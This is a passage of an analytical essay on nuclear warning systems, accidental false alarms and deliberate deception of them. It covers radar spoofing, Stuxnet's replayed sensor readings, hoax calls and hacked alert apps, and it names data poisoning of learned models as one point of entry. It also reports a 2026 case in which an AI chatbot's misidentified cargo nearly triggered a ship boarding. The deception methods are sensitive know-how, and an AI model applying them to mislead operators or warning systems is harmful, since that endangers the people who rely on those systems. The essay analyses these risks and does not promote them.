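# Deceiving a rival's warning systems: engineered misperception as a cause of deterrence failure

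## Warning systems, deterrence and accidental false alarms

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the attacker expects the victim to have nuclear weapons left to fire. If a surprise attack could destroy a state's whole arsenal, a rival would be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Nuclear-armed states therefore try to maintain a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines hidden at sea are the usual example. Missiles in hardened silos or on mobile launchers serve the same purpose, but less reliably.

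Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe is happening. A leader who wrongly thinks that missiles are on their way may retaliate against a country that has not attacked, and one who does not recognise a real attack may lose the chance to respond. To avoid both errors, states run warning systems, which are the sensors, data links, software and people that leaders rely on to judge whether an attack is under way. These systems have raised false alarms by accident many times. A rival could also try to make them fail, and the record of accidental alarms is the natural starting point for judging how much that would add to the danger.

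### Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

A state that trusts its second-strike force can wait before responding to a warning. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how Soviet planners in the late 1960s considered launching on warning but chose to absorb an attack first and then retaliate. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet silos, and Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for leaders to decide on a response. The planners accepted very large losses under this policy. In one Soviet document, they assumed that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

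Launch on warning is a posture that allows a state to retaliate on sensor evidence, before incoming weapons have exploded. Its appeal is clearest for missiles in silos, whose positions are fixed and known. An accurate strike could destroy them, and perhaps also the communications needed to order their use. According to Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, some Russian analysts favour the posture because it would keep the threat of retaliation credible even if Russia's forces could not survive a first strike. Similar arguments led both superpowers to develop the option during the Cold War.

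Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020, and a 2024 revision widened the wording from an attack with ballistic missiles to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig doubts that this makes launch on warning Russia's preferred response. The text may serve mainly to complicate an attacker's calculations.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, reports outside analysts' objection that the time pressure involved in firing early could lead to an accidental launch. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) calls the posture unnecessary because a large part of the American and Russian forces would survive even a massive attack. If that is right, a leader gains little by firing early. But the argument also assumes that command links would survive, which no state has had to test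 in a real attack.

A long-range missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detection, assessment, communication, decision and launch would all have to happen in that time. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) estimate that the president would have under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose one.

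The time to respond can feel even shorter. In October 1979 a US radar mistook an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The report reached William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

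### From sensor to leader

Infrared satellites usually give the first warning by detecting the hot exhaust of a rising missile. The number and direction of the plumes help analysts tell a test from an attack. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed into their field of view. Under a rule known as dual phenomenology, two types of sensor that work on different physical principles must agree before operators believe an alarm. Sunlight may confuse an infrared detector, for example, but it should not produce a radar echo.

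According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), American satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a long-range attack, while the older northern radars gave about 15. A leader who insisted that both systems agree would have spent roughly half of the missiles' flight time waiting.

In the United States, the data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command whose Cold War command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. During the alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers turned sensor data into warning messages and sent them to other command posts, including the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's officers also assessed how much confidence the warning deserved. Duty officers could convene a first conference call to compare displays,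 then a "threat assessment conference" with senior commanders. A warning not dismissed during these steps would go to the president. The present American network for commanding nuclear forces is much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

The Soviet chain had an extra step before a launch. An alarm passed from the satellite control centre to the headquarters of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff, whose duty officer would set up a call between the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet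 territory. A false alarm could therefore have brought the Soviet Union closer to a launch without being enough to cause one.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. A missed attack is a real attack that the system does not report, or that its users do not believe. With a given set of sensors, designers can usually reduce one kind of failure only by accepting more of the other.

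Harmless events and real launches can look alike to a warning system, so changing the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gives every reading a score. Scores average 0 in quiet conditions and 3 during an attack, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the alarm sounds at any score above 1.5, it sounds for 6.7 percent of quiet readings and misses 6.7 percent of attacks. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6 percent, but the system then misses 31 percent of attacks. To reduce both errors at once, designers need better evidence, from sharper sensors or additional independent ones.

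Waiting for that evidence is also risky, because a correct warning that arrives too late is of little use to a state that plans to launch before impact. Barrett distinguishes launch on warning in the narrow sense from "launch under attack", a stricter variant that requires data from more independent sensors before a decision begins. The stricter variant is less prone to false alarms but leaves less time to act.

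People also shift the threshold. After the failures of 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing "a real alarm to be ignored". Soviet operators knew their equipment was unreliable and tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions, which Podvig counts among the factors that reduced the danger. The same habit would have made a real attack easier to miss, although the Soviet plan to retaliate after the first explosions limited the consequences of missing one.

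### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Press reports blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the official findings were less definite. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office of the US Congress, attributes the alarm to test data inadvertently fed into the live warning computers. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of work had not reproduced the exact failure, and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

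According to the National Security Archive, the alarm ended when other warning systems showed no Soviet launches. This detail comes from a well-known story about a phone call that woke Brzezinski at three in the morning, but the date of the call is uncertain. The Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980 but attributes it to the simulated attack behind the November 1979 alarm. The two alarms had different causes, and retellings often merge them.

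The 1980 alarms came from faulty hardware. NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines, and these were formatted as attack warnings with zeros in the missile-count field. On 3 June a failing component began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at the Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

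A comparison with the sensors stopped the alarm. No satellite or radar had produced output that could explain the false numbers, and NORAD's own warning screen, which received its data by another route, never showed them. NORAD declared that there was no attack, and the alert ended 33 minutes after the first false display. Three days later the same fault sent crews to their bombers again, despite a software change meant to catch it. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but not in the people who checked them.

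Dual phenomenology could not keep this error out of the warning chain, because the false numbers entered after the satellites and radars, which were working correctly. The officers were safe because they could still check the sensor data separately. NORAD afterwards stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages, added checks on outgoing messages and gave its command post a display of what the other posts were receiving. It also spent $16 million moving software testing to a separate site so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the live system. GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but was less hopeful about sensors that pick up real but misleading objects, since "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

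### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service only nine months earlier reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the satellites' visual picture did not confirm the launches, and the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. By his own account, he also doubted it because a surprise attack seemed unlikely, a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles, and the system was new and had raised false alarms before. A commission reportedly traced the error to software that misread the signal in difficult lighting.

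In Podvig's reconstruction, the first alarm appears to have travelled automatically to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. This differs from the popular version, in which Petrov saved the world by refusing to pass the alarm on. There is no evidence that General Staff officers were preparing to treat the alarm as a real attack, and they could have gone no further than the preliminary command. Petrov's judgement helped, but the Soviet habit of waiting for explosions would probably have prevented a launch without him. His report would have mattered far more under a true launch-on-warning posture.

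The alarm of 25 January 1995 involved a real rocket. Scientists launched a Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres and entered the view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site. The warning system apparently generated an alarm, and word of it reached a command centre in Moscow.

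How much further the alarm went is disputed. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that links Russian leaders to the command system. Podvig finds no disinterested, knowledgeable source that confirms this, and cites some evidence that aides showed Yeltsin the terminal only after the event. No account suggests that the leadership issued the preliminary command, so it is hard to name a single act that stopped the alarm. A single rocket heading towards the North Pole was weak evidence of an attack, and Russian procedure did not require anyone to respond at once. After the incident, Norway changed how it gave notice of launches.

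### An AI error in 2026

Accidental errors of this kind have continued since the Cold War. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the American military, falsely stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

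*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the finding look like ordinary, reviewed work. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

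Nobody had reported an attack, so this was not a false alarm in the sense used above, but it closely resembles June 1980. In both cases an error entered after the data were collected, reached readers in a form they were used to trusting, and was corrected by going back to the original data. In this case the sources describe a chatbot's mistake, which no enemy had planted. One source said that the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further and treats the episode as one that could have led to human extinction. That seems too strong for a boarding that never took place, since several more decisions in Washington and Beijing would have had to go wrong. But the error did bring two nuclear powers within a short time of an armed encounter.

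More capable AI might have caught most of these mistakes. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. With access to the whole warning chain, it could have instantly compared the displays of June 1980 with the sensors, which had detected no attack, and it might have recognised the lighting problem of 1983 as quickly. The Norwegian rocket is a harder case, because notice of the launch never arrived and reasoning could not have supplied it. Even so, a better reasoner could have recognised that one rocket was weak evidence of an attack. If better reasoning did remove unintended errors, the errors that remained would be those a rival caused deliberately.

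## What engineered misperception is, and the recorded cases

A false belief about an attack is engineered misperception if another actor caused it on purpose, and accidental misperception if nobody intended it. The two can look identical from inside a command post. In November 1979, test data caused a false alarm at NORAD. If a Soviet agent had loaded that data, the officers on duty would have seen the same displays, and only an inquiry into how the data got there could have told them that an enemy was responsible.

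One test of whether a misperception was engineered is whether the observer would have held the false belief if nobody had intended it. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 alarmed Russia by accident. If a state had fired the same rocket along the same path without notice, hoping to frighten Moscow, it would have engineered the alarm, although the Russian radar reading would have been accurate in both cases.

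Some misperceptions are only partly engineered. Suppose a state fakes the approach of one aircraft to study an enemy's radar, and the enemy concludes that an invasion has begun. The state engineered the belief in the aircraft, but the belief in an invasion is accidental because the state never wanted it. A government may also notice a rival's honest mistake and decide not to correct it, in which case nobody engineered the mistake but its persistence is partly deliberate.

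Military writers usually define deception more narrowly. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA's research office, call it "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". In their account, a deceiver aims to shape the target's beliefs, then influence its actions, and finally benefit from them. They would judge a deception by whether it produced that benefit. Engineered misperception requires only that someone believe the falsehood, since a hoaxer with nothing to gain can still start a crisis. Daniel and colleagues likewise distinguish lying from deception, which requires the audience to believe the lie.

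### Four results and five points of entry

Engineered misperception can cause a false alarm or a missed attack, the same two failures that accidents produce. It can also cause misattribution, where the victim blames a real or apparent attack on the wrong actor. A fourth result is lost trust, where users discount the warning system's correct reports along with the false ones. Lost trust is unusual because exposing the fake does not prevent it. Users who learn that someone has tampered with their system have good reason to doubt its next report.

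One act can have several of these results. For example, a caller who impersonates an enemy minister and threatens war causes both a false alarm and a misattribution.

A deceiver can introduce the falsehood at five points:

- In the world, the deceiver stages a real launch, exercise or troop movement so that accurate observation leads to a wrong conclusion.
- At the sensor, the deceiver supplies a counterfeit signal, such as a radar echo from an aircraft that does not exist.
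- On the data link, the sensors work properly, but someone alters or invents the messages between them and the people who use them. A failing component did this by accident in June 1980.
- In a learned model, software trained on examples misreads genuine data, perhaps because of data poisoning, the corruption of those examples.
- With the leader, the deceiver bypasses the equipment altogether and uses a forged message, a phone call or a news story.

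Where false information enters determines which checks can expose it. In June 1980, a comparison with satellite and radar data exposed the error. The same check would not have exposed a staged launch, because the launch would have appeared in that data. It also would not help a president who is on the phone with an impostor.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence that states use to judge one another. Signals are statements or actions whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a public threat. They are easy to send, and a lying state can send the same signal as a truthful one. Indices are evidence about an actor's future behavior that observers believe is tied to its real capabilities or intentions. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas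 of International Politics* describes them as too costly, or too integral to the actor's basic make-up, to fake.

Warning systems mainly monitor indices. An attacker is unlikely to announce a surprise attack, but it cannot launch hundreds of missiles without producing hundreds of hot exhaust plumes. A deceiver who wanted to stage those plumes physically would need the missiles.

The weakness lies in how the evidence reaches the observer. A radar operator sees only a radio echo, not the aircraft itself, and an echo can be easy to produce. If a deceiver can create the echo without the aircraft, the operator gives the trust that an index deserves to something almost as easy to fake as a diplomatic note. Jervis recognized that indices were vulnerable to this, and part of his work concerned how states manipulate them.

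### Misleading a target and confusing it

Deceivers also differ in what they want the target to believe. Daniel and colleagues distinguish misleading deception, which makes the target confident of one wrong explanation, from ambiguity-increasing deception, which leaves the target unsure what to believe.

Their clearest example of misleading deception is the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany could not hide the troops gathering near the Soviet border, so it presented the build-up as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before attacking, and the deception encouraged him to keep waiting for one. The historian Barton Whaley wrote that this made him "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". In the terms used here, Germany engineered a missed attack by staging events in the world, so that Soviet observers saw the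 troops but misunderstood their purpose.

Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan that protected the Normandy landings of 1944, relied more on ambiguity. The Allies simulated threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Some were more convincing than others, but together they helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. A year earlier, before the invasion of Sicily, the British had faked threats to other Mediterranean targets and twice pretended to postpone the fake invasions. German officers later testified to confusion about both the place and the date of the real one.

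Daniel and colleagues treat the two types as ends of a scale. Most large deceptions aim to mislead, because the deceiver gains most when the target is confident and wrong, but few succeed completely. Prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility, so a plan to mislead often only confuses its target.

Confusion may be enough to defeat a state that relies on launch on warning. *Military Deception*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a US Army manual on the effects of ambiguity. According to the manual, an uncertain commander may delay a decision until it is too late, or not act at all. A president who waited for a clearer picture could lose the option of launching before impact. Provoking a launch by faking an attack should be harder, because the leader would normally have to be nearly certain that the attack was real. However, a leader who expected to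 lose the whole arsenal might launch with less certainty.

### The cases in outline

The table classifies the main cases. It includes two, from 1964 and 2018, because people suspected deception, though there may have been none.

| Case | The falsehood | Point of entry | Result | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941 | An exercise for an invasion of Britain | World | Missed attack | Germany |
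| Ghost aircraft off Cuba, 1962 | A US fighter approaching Cuba | Sensor | False alarm | The CIA, by a participant's account |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Torpedo boats attacking US destroyers | None; the White House suspected the sensor | False alarm | Probably nobody |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Normal readings from damaged machines | Data link | Missed attack | Probably the US and Israel; neither has officially admitted it |
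| Call to President Zardari, 2008 | A threat from India's foreign minister | Leader | False alarm and misattribution | Disputed |
| AWD News story, 2016 | An Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan | Leader | False alarm and misattribution | A website with unknown motives |
| Syrian air defences, 2018 | Missiles approaching airbases | Unknown | False alarm | Disputed; perhaps nobody |
| Ukrainian and Russian alert apps, 2026 | Nuclear and other attacks | Data link | False alarm, quickly corrected | Hacking groups claimed it; unverified |

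None of these deceptions worked by corrupting a learned model.

### Ghosts on the radar

In the early 1960s the CIA was developing the Oxcart, a fast, high-flying spy plane, and needed to know how small an aircraft Soviet radars could detect. In *Engineering in the CIA*, Poteat (1999) recalls that his team found out by making the radars display aircraft that did not exist. Their system, PALLADIUM, received a radar's signal and sent it back after a delay. The engineers made the false echo appear to move by varying the delay, and could make it look like a large aircraft or a very small one. A National Security Agency team listened to Soviet communications to learn which false aircraft the radar operators had noticed.

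During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the team installed PALLADIUM on a destroyer off the Cuban coast and simulated an American fighter flying from Key West towards Cuba. A submarine was to surface in Havana Bay and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the simulated fighter's path. The Americans expected the Soviet operators to report the intruder and then switch on the radar that guided their SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. The smallest sphere the operators reported would show how small an aircraft that radar could track.

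Cuban fighters took off to intercept the intruder, and the engineers kept the ghost aircraft just ahead of them. When a pilot radioed that he had the aircraft in sight and was about to attack, Poteat nodded to his engineer, who switched the system off.

The pilot had reported seeing an aircraft that was not there, and the deception ended only because the deceivers chose to end it. His report was not an independent check on the radar. He knew that his controllers were tracking an intruder and presumably knew where to look, so the false echo had shaped what he expected to see.

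PALLADIUM fits the definition, although the CIA wanted to take a measurement and was not trying to make anyone believe that war had begun. It could not control what else the Soviet and Cuban commanders might conclude. Soviet crews in Cuba were ready to fire, and during the same crisis they shot down a real American U-2 with an SA-2 missile. The details of the ghost flight come from one participant's memoir, written more than 30 years later.

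Two years later, in early August 1964, the destroyers *Maddox* and *Turner Joy* reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. The crews had detected the boats only by radar and sonar. Poteat's superior showed him fragments of the *Maddox* radar log and asked whether the boats were real, or whether someone could have spoofed the radar as PALLADIUM had spoofed Soviet ones. Poteat later learned that the question came from the White House.

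Poteat asked about visibility, thunderstorms, the state of the sea, the speed of the boats and any other ships or aircraft nearby, but nobody told him. After about an hour he replied that he would have to accept the operator's word that there were boats. The next morning's newspapers reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam.

Poteat eventually learned that there had been severe thunderstorms and rough seas that night, conditions in which ships' radar and sonar are unreliable. The supposed boats had never produced solid tracks moving steadily towards the destroyers, as attacking boats would have done. He concluded that there had been no attack, and historians now broadly agree. The misperception was therefore accidental, and no one corrected it in time to affect the decision. The question put to Poteat was also too narrow, because it offered only real boats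 or electronic deception. His questions about the weather could have pointed to a third possibility, that the conditions had caused false readings.

In Syria in April 2018, as in Cuba, the defenders reported contact with a target that did not exist, and the same explanations remain open. On the night of 16 April, Syrian air defences fired several missiles, and state media announced that they had shot down missiles aimed at the Shayrat airbase in Homs province. State television broadcast pictures of an interception. DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018) reports that a few hours later a military source told the state news agency that there had been no external attack and that a false alarm had triggered the sirens and the firing.

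An anonymous commander of a militia allied with the Syrian government gave Reuters another explanation. He blamed a "joint electronic operation" by Israel and the United States against the Syrian radars, and said Russian experts had come to deal with the problem. The Times of Israel's *Syrian officer* reports the claim alongside apparent denials. A Pentagon spokeswoman said there were no American operations in the area, and an Israeli military spokesman said he was "not aware" of the incident.

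The denials do not rule out such an operation, since a state that had carried one out would probably want to keep its methods secret. But the accusation rests on one anonymous source, from a side with an obvious interest in blaming foreign interference for its own mistake. The United States, France and Britain had struck Syria days earlier, and Syria had accused Israel of a separate strike on 9 April. Crews expecting another attack could have fired at nothing without being deceived. Electronic deception is possible, but the public evidence gives little reason to think it more likely than an accident.

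### Threats that nobody had made

On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began a series of attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan and threatened military action. Pakistan's air force went on "highest alert" for the next 24 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. Pakistani officials said it also scrambled fighters. The caller needed only a telephone, because India's anger at Pakistan over the attacks was real and made a threat of retaliation easy to believe.

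The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, made the simplest check by telephoning the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her that he had made no such call. But his denial was a signal in Jervis's sense, because a government that planned to attack could have said the same thing. Rice remained worried enough to cut short a visit to Europe and fly to South Asia on 3 December.

Indian officials accidentally added to the confusion. American diplomatic cables reported in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* show that a senior official in India's foreign ministry told the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had indeed phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day. On 3 December the official corrected her account, saying that Mukherjee had spoken only to Pakistan's foreign minister. That call was genuine, was made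 on the evening of the hoax and contained no threats. The US ambassador suspected that the official had been misled by talking points Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. On 4 December, six days after the hoax, the ambassador reported his conclusion that Mukherjee had not called the president.

Who made the call is still disputed. Pakistani officials first said the caller's number was in Delhi, and Indian officials replied that someone could have manipulated it. A year later, investigators told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held for the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a British SIM card from inside Hyderabad jail, but The Hindu reported that he was in a Karachi prison. Pakistan's military spokesman said he did not believe the story.

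According to the investigators, Sheikh reportedly first rang Mukherjee's office, claiming to be the president of Pakistan. Indian officials began to verify his identity and told him that the minister would call back. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. If this is right, he tried a similar trick on three governments in one night and succeeded only with Pakistan's, which put his call through. Dawn also reports that investigators reached their findings within hours, and that intelligence officers raided the jail the next morning and found the phones. If so, some Pakistani officials knew who had made the calls days before American diplomats did.

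A fake news story deceived another Pakistani leader in 2016. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. Israel's defence ministry then called the report fictitious, which ended the exchange.

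This case took even less effort than the hoax call, because the deceiver never contacted the victim. It is also less certain that anyone was targeting a leader. The site may have only wanted to attract readers, in which case it intended to create the false belief but not to provoke the nuclear threat that followed. Nothing suggests that either country moved its forces. The episode shows that a crude falsehood can lead a minister to make a public nuclear threat, though such a threat falls far short of a decision to launch.

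The Modern War Institute article connects the story to catalytic war, a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. It also describes a more elaborate hoax from 2014. Residents of St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received a text message falsely warning of toxic fumes after an explosion at a chemical plant. Fake media outlets repeated the claim, and a video showed a masked man, supposedly from the Islamic State, next to footage of an explosion. A resident who tried to check the message could have found several apparent confirmations, but they were all part of the hoax, so their agreement gave little reason to believe it.

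### Fake nuclear alerts in November 2026

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 1 November 2026, Ukraine's Air Alert app began sending false warnings of radiation, chemical attack and street fighting in Kyiv. One message said that Russia had launched an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, and that a nuclear alert was in force. Some alerts used the recorded voice that users knew from real emergencies, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*. The app had 6.6 million active users at the start of the year.

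The attackers had broken into the workstation of the operator on duty, from which they could send alerts through the normal channel, according to the developers' account in 24 Канал's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026). They had not touched the sensors that track Russian missiles or the users' phones. Because the alerts did come from the app's own operator account, checking the sender would not have exposed the fake, but comparing the alerts with the underlying evidence would have, as a similar comparison did in ending the alarm of June 1980.

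Ukraine's air force soon announced that there was no radiation threat and that the enemy appeared to have compromised the app. All-clear messages followed. Sirens and the other warning channels still worked, so people could check the app against them. In *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Kyiv residents described brief surprise but no panic. One said she had understood almost immediately that the message might be false.

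Hours later, users of an app run by Russia's Ministry of Emergency Situations received messages saying that nuclear warheads were on their way to every region of Russia. Cook (2026) notes in *Ukraine and Russia hit by hoax nuclear threat alerts after cyberattacks* that, according to Russian media, the messages described Ukrainian P1-SUN drones carrying the warheads. At least one message contained slang, profanity and insults about Russia, so its writer was apparently not trying very hard to be believed. The ministry said the app was only a supplementary source of information and that its main public warning system was unaffected.

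Hitcore Corp, a previously unknown group, claimed the hack in Ukraine, and DC8044, which describes itself as an independent group based in Kyiv, claimed the one in Russia. Reuters could not verify who was responsible for either. The Ukrainian air force blamed Russia and pointed out that the alerts were in Russian, although Ukrainian law requires official messages to be in Ukrainian. The language is weak evidence, because anyone staging a false flag could have written in Russian. Russia had an obvious interest in disrupting the app, but the claims and accusations so far do not establish whether its government was involved.

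Ukrainian officials thought trust was the real target. Ivan Slychko of Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation said such attacks were also meant to create distrust and a feeling of insecurity, but that the public had mostly stayed calm (Чиренко, 2026, *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"*). This is an official's interpretation of the attackers' motives, and his judgement that they failed is hard to test after only three days. Rumours also spread that the app had leaked users' locations. The developers denied this and said claims of viruses and hacked accounts were an attempt to make people delete the app.

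Few people believed the messages, but the developers still had to suspend the app to stop the false alerts, and restoring its main functions took about two hours. Ukrainian authorities were warning at the time that another large Russian strike could come within days. If missiles had arrived during those two hours, people who relied on the app could have received no warning.

Hackers had tried similar things before. In 2023 they reportedly interrupted several Russian radio stations with false warnings of air raids and missile strikes, and another group sent some users of an Israeli rocket-alert app a warning about a nuclear bomb, according to Antoniuk. These systems all warn the public, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on systems that warn a state's leaders. A spokesman for Ukraine's air force said that the country's security and defence forces worked normally throughout the attack on the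 app.

### False reassurance

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, hid a real danger, whereas most of these fakes signaled a false one. It infected the industrial controllers of the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and made the machines run in ways that damaged them. It also recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to the monitoring system during the attack, so the plant looked healthy to its operators while the equipment was failing.

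The attack may have destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges. The operators could see that machines were breaking, but nothing on their instruments suggested sabotage, and ordinary causes such as poor parts were plausible. The deception ended when outside researchers found the worm on other computers and worked out what it did. Journalists and security researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged a role.

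Iran's false reassurance at Natanz, which was not a nuclear warning system, lasted for months. False displays could hide an incoming missile for half an hour at most, because by then it would have struck. But for a state that plans to launch on warning, that half hour could be as damaging as the months were for Iran.

### Whether anyone has faked a strategic missile warning

No publicly documented case appears to exist of an adversary making a nuclear power's warning system report a nonexistent strategic missile attack. The closest case is PALLADIUM, which Poteat writes that the CIA used against a variety of Soviet radars around the world. The Cuban operation was designed to make an early-warning radar track a false target during a nuclear crisis, but the false targets were aircraft and the radars belonged to air defences. The attacks on nuclear early warning in the Modern War Institute article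 are scenarios that the article labels as fictional.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A state that had deceived a rival's warning system would want to keep the method secret so it could use it again, and the victim would be reluctant to reveal the weakness. Investigators might also record a successful deception as a malfunction. Still, most of the well-known nuclear false alarms have specific physical explanations, and the official findings on the less certain case of November 1979 gave no sign of sabotage.

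The confirmed cases show that the separate parts of such an attack are feasible. The CIA created convincing false targets on a military radar, Stuxnet hid an attack from the people monitoring the equipment, and a telephone call put a nuclear-armed country's air force on alert. Nobody is known to have combined these methods against a strategic warning system. Such a system would be much better protected than a phone app and would require several sources to agree.

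Victims usually discovered the truth through a channel that the deceiver did not control, such as the sirens in Kyiv or a call to the real Indian foreign minister. Ukraine's air force corrected the false alerts quickly, but Syria took hours to retract its claim of an attack, and the US ambassador in Delhi took six days to establish whether a phone call had happened. An American president would have less than 10 minutes to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles hit.

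## How a deliberate deceiver changes the odds that an alarm is real

A leader with less than 10 minutes to decide needs to know how likely it is that an alarm is real. That depends on how reliable the sensors are, how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and whether someone might be faking it. Bayes' rule combines these factors. The probability of an attack given an alarm equals the chance that an attack occurs and sets off the alarm, divided by the chance that the alarm sounds for any reason.

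### One alarm, then two

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given hour is p = 1 in 10,000. That rate, an attack every 14 months on average, fits a severe crisis better than an ordinary week. A satellite and a radar each detect a real attack with chance d = 0.99 and raise a false alarm in a quiet hour with chance f = 0.001.

If one sensor sounds, the probability of an attack is p·d / (p·d + (1−p)·f), or about 9 percent. In 100 million hours, there would be 10,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 9,900 of them. It would also raise 99,990 false alarms. Ten out of eleven alarms would be false, even though the sensor is rarely wrong in any particular hour, because hours without an attack are so much more common than hours with one.

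A second alarm raises the probability of an attack to about 99 percent. Both sensors would detect 9,801 of the 10,000 attacks, but they would both give false alarms in the same quiet hour only about 100 times. The formula for this probability is p·d² / (p·d² + (1−p)·f²), where p is the probability of an attack before any alarm, d is each sensor's detection rate, and f is its false alarm rate.

Almost all of this improvement comes from squaring f, which is correct only if the two sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. Dual phenomenology is meant to secure this independence. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes it as an example of a wider practice in intelligence work, where analysts often require at least two independent ways of characterising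 an event.

### How rarely accidents coincide

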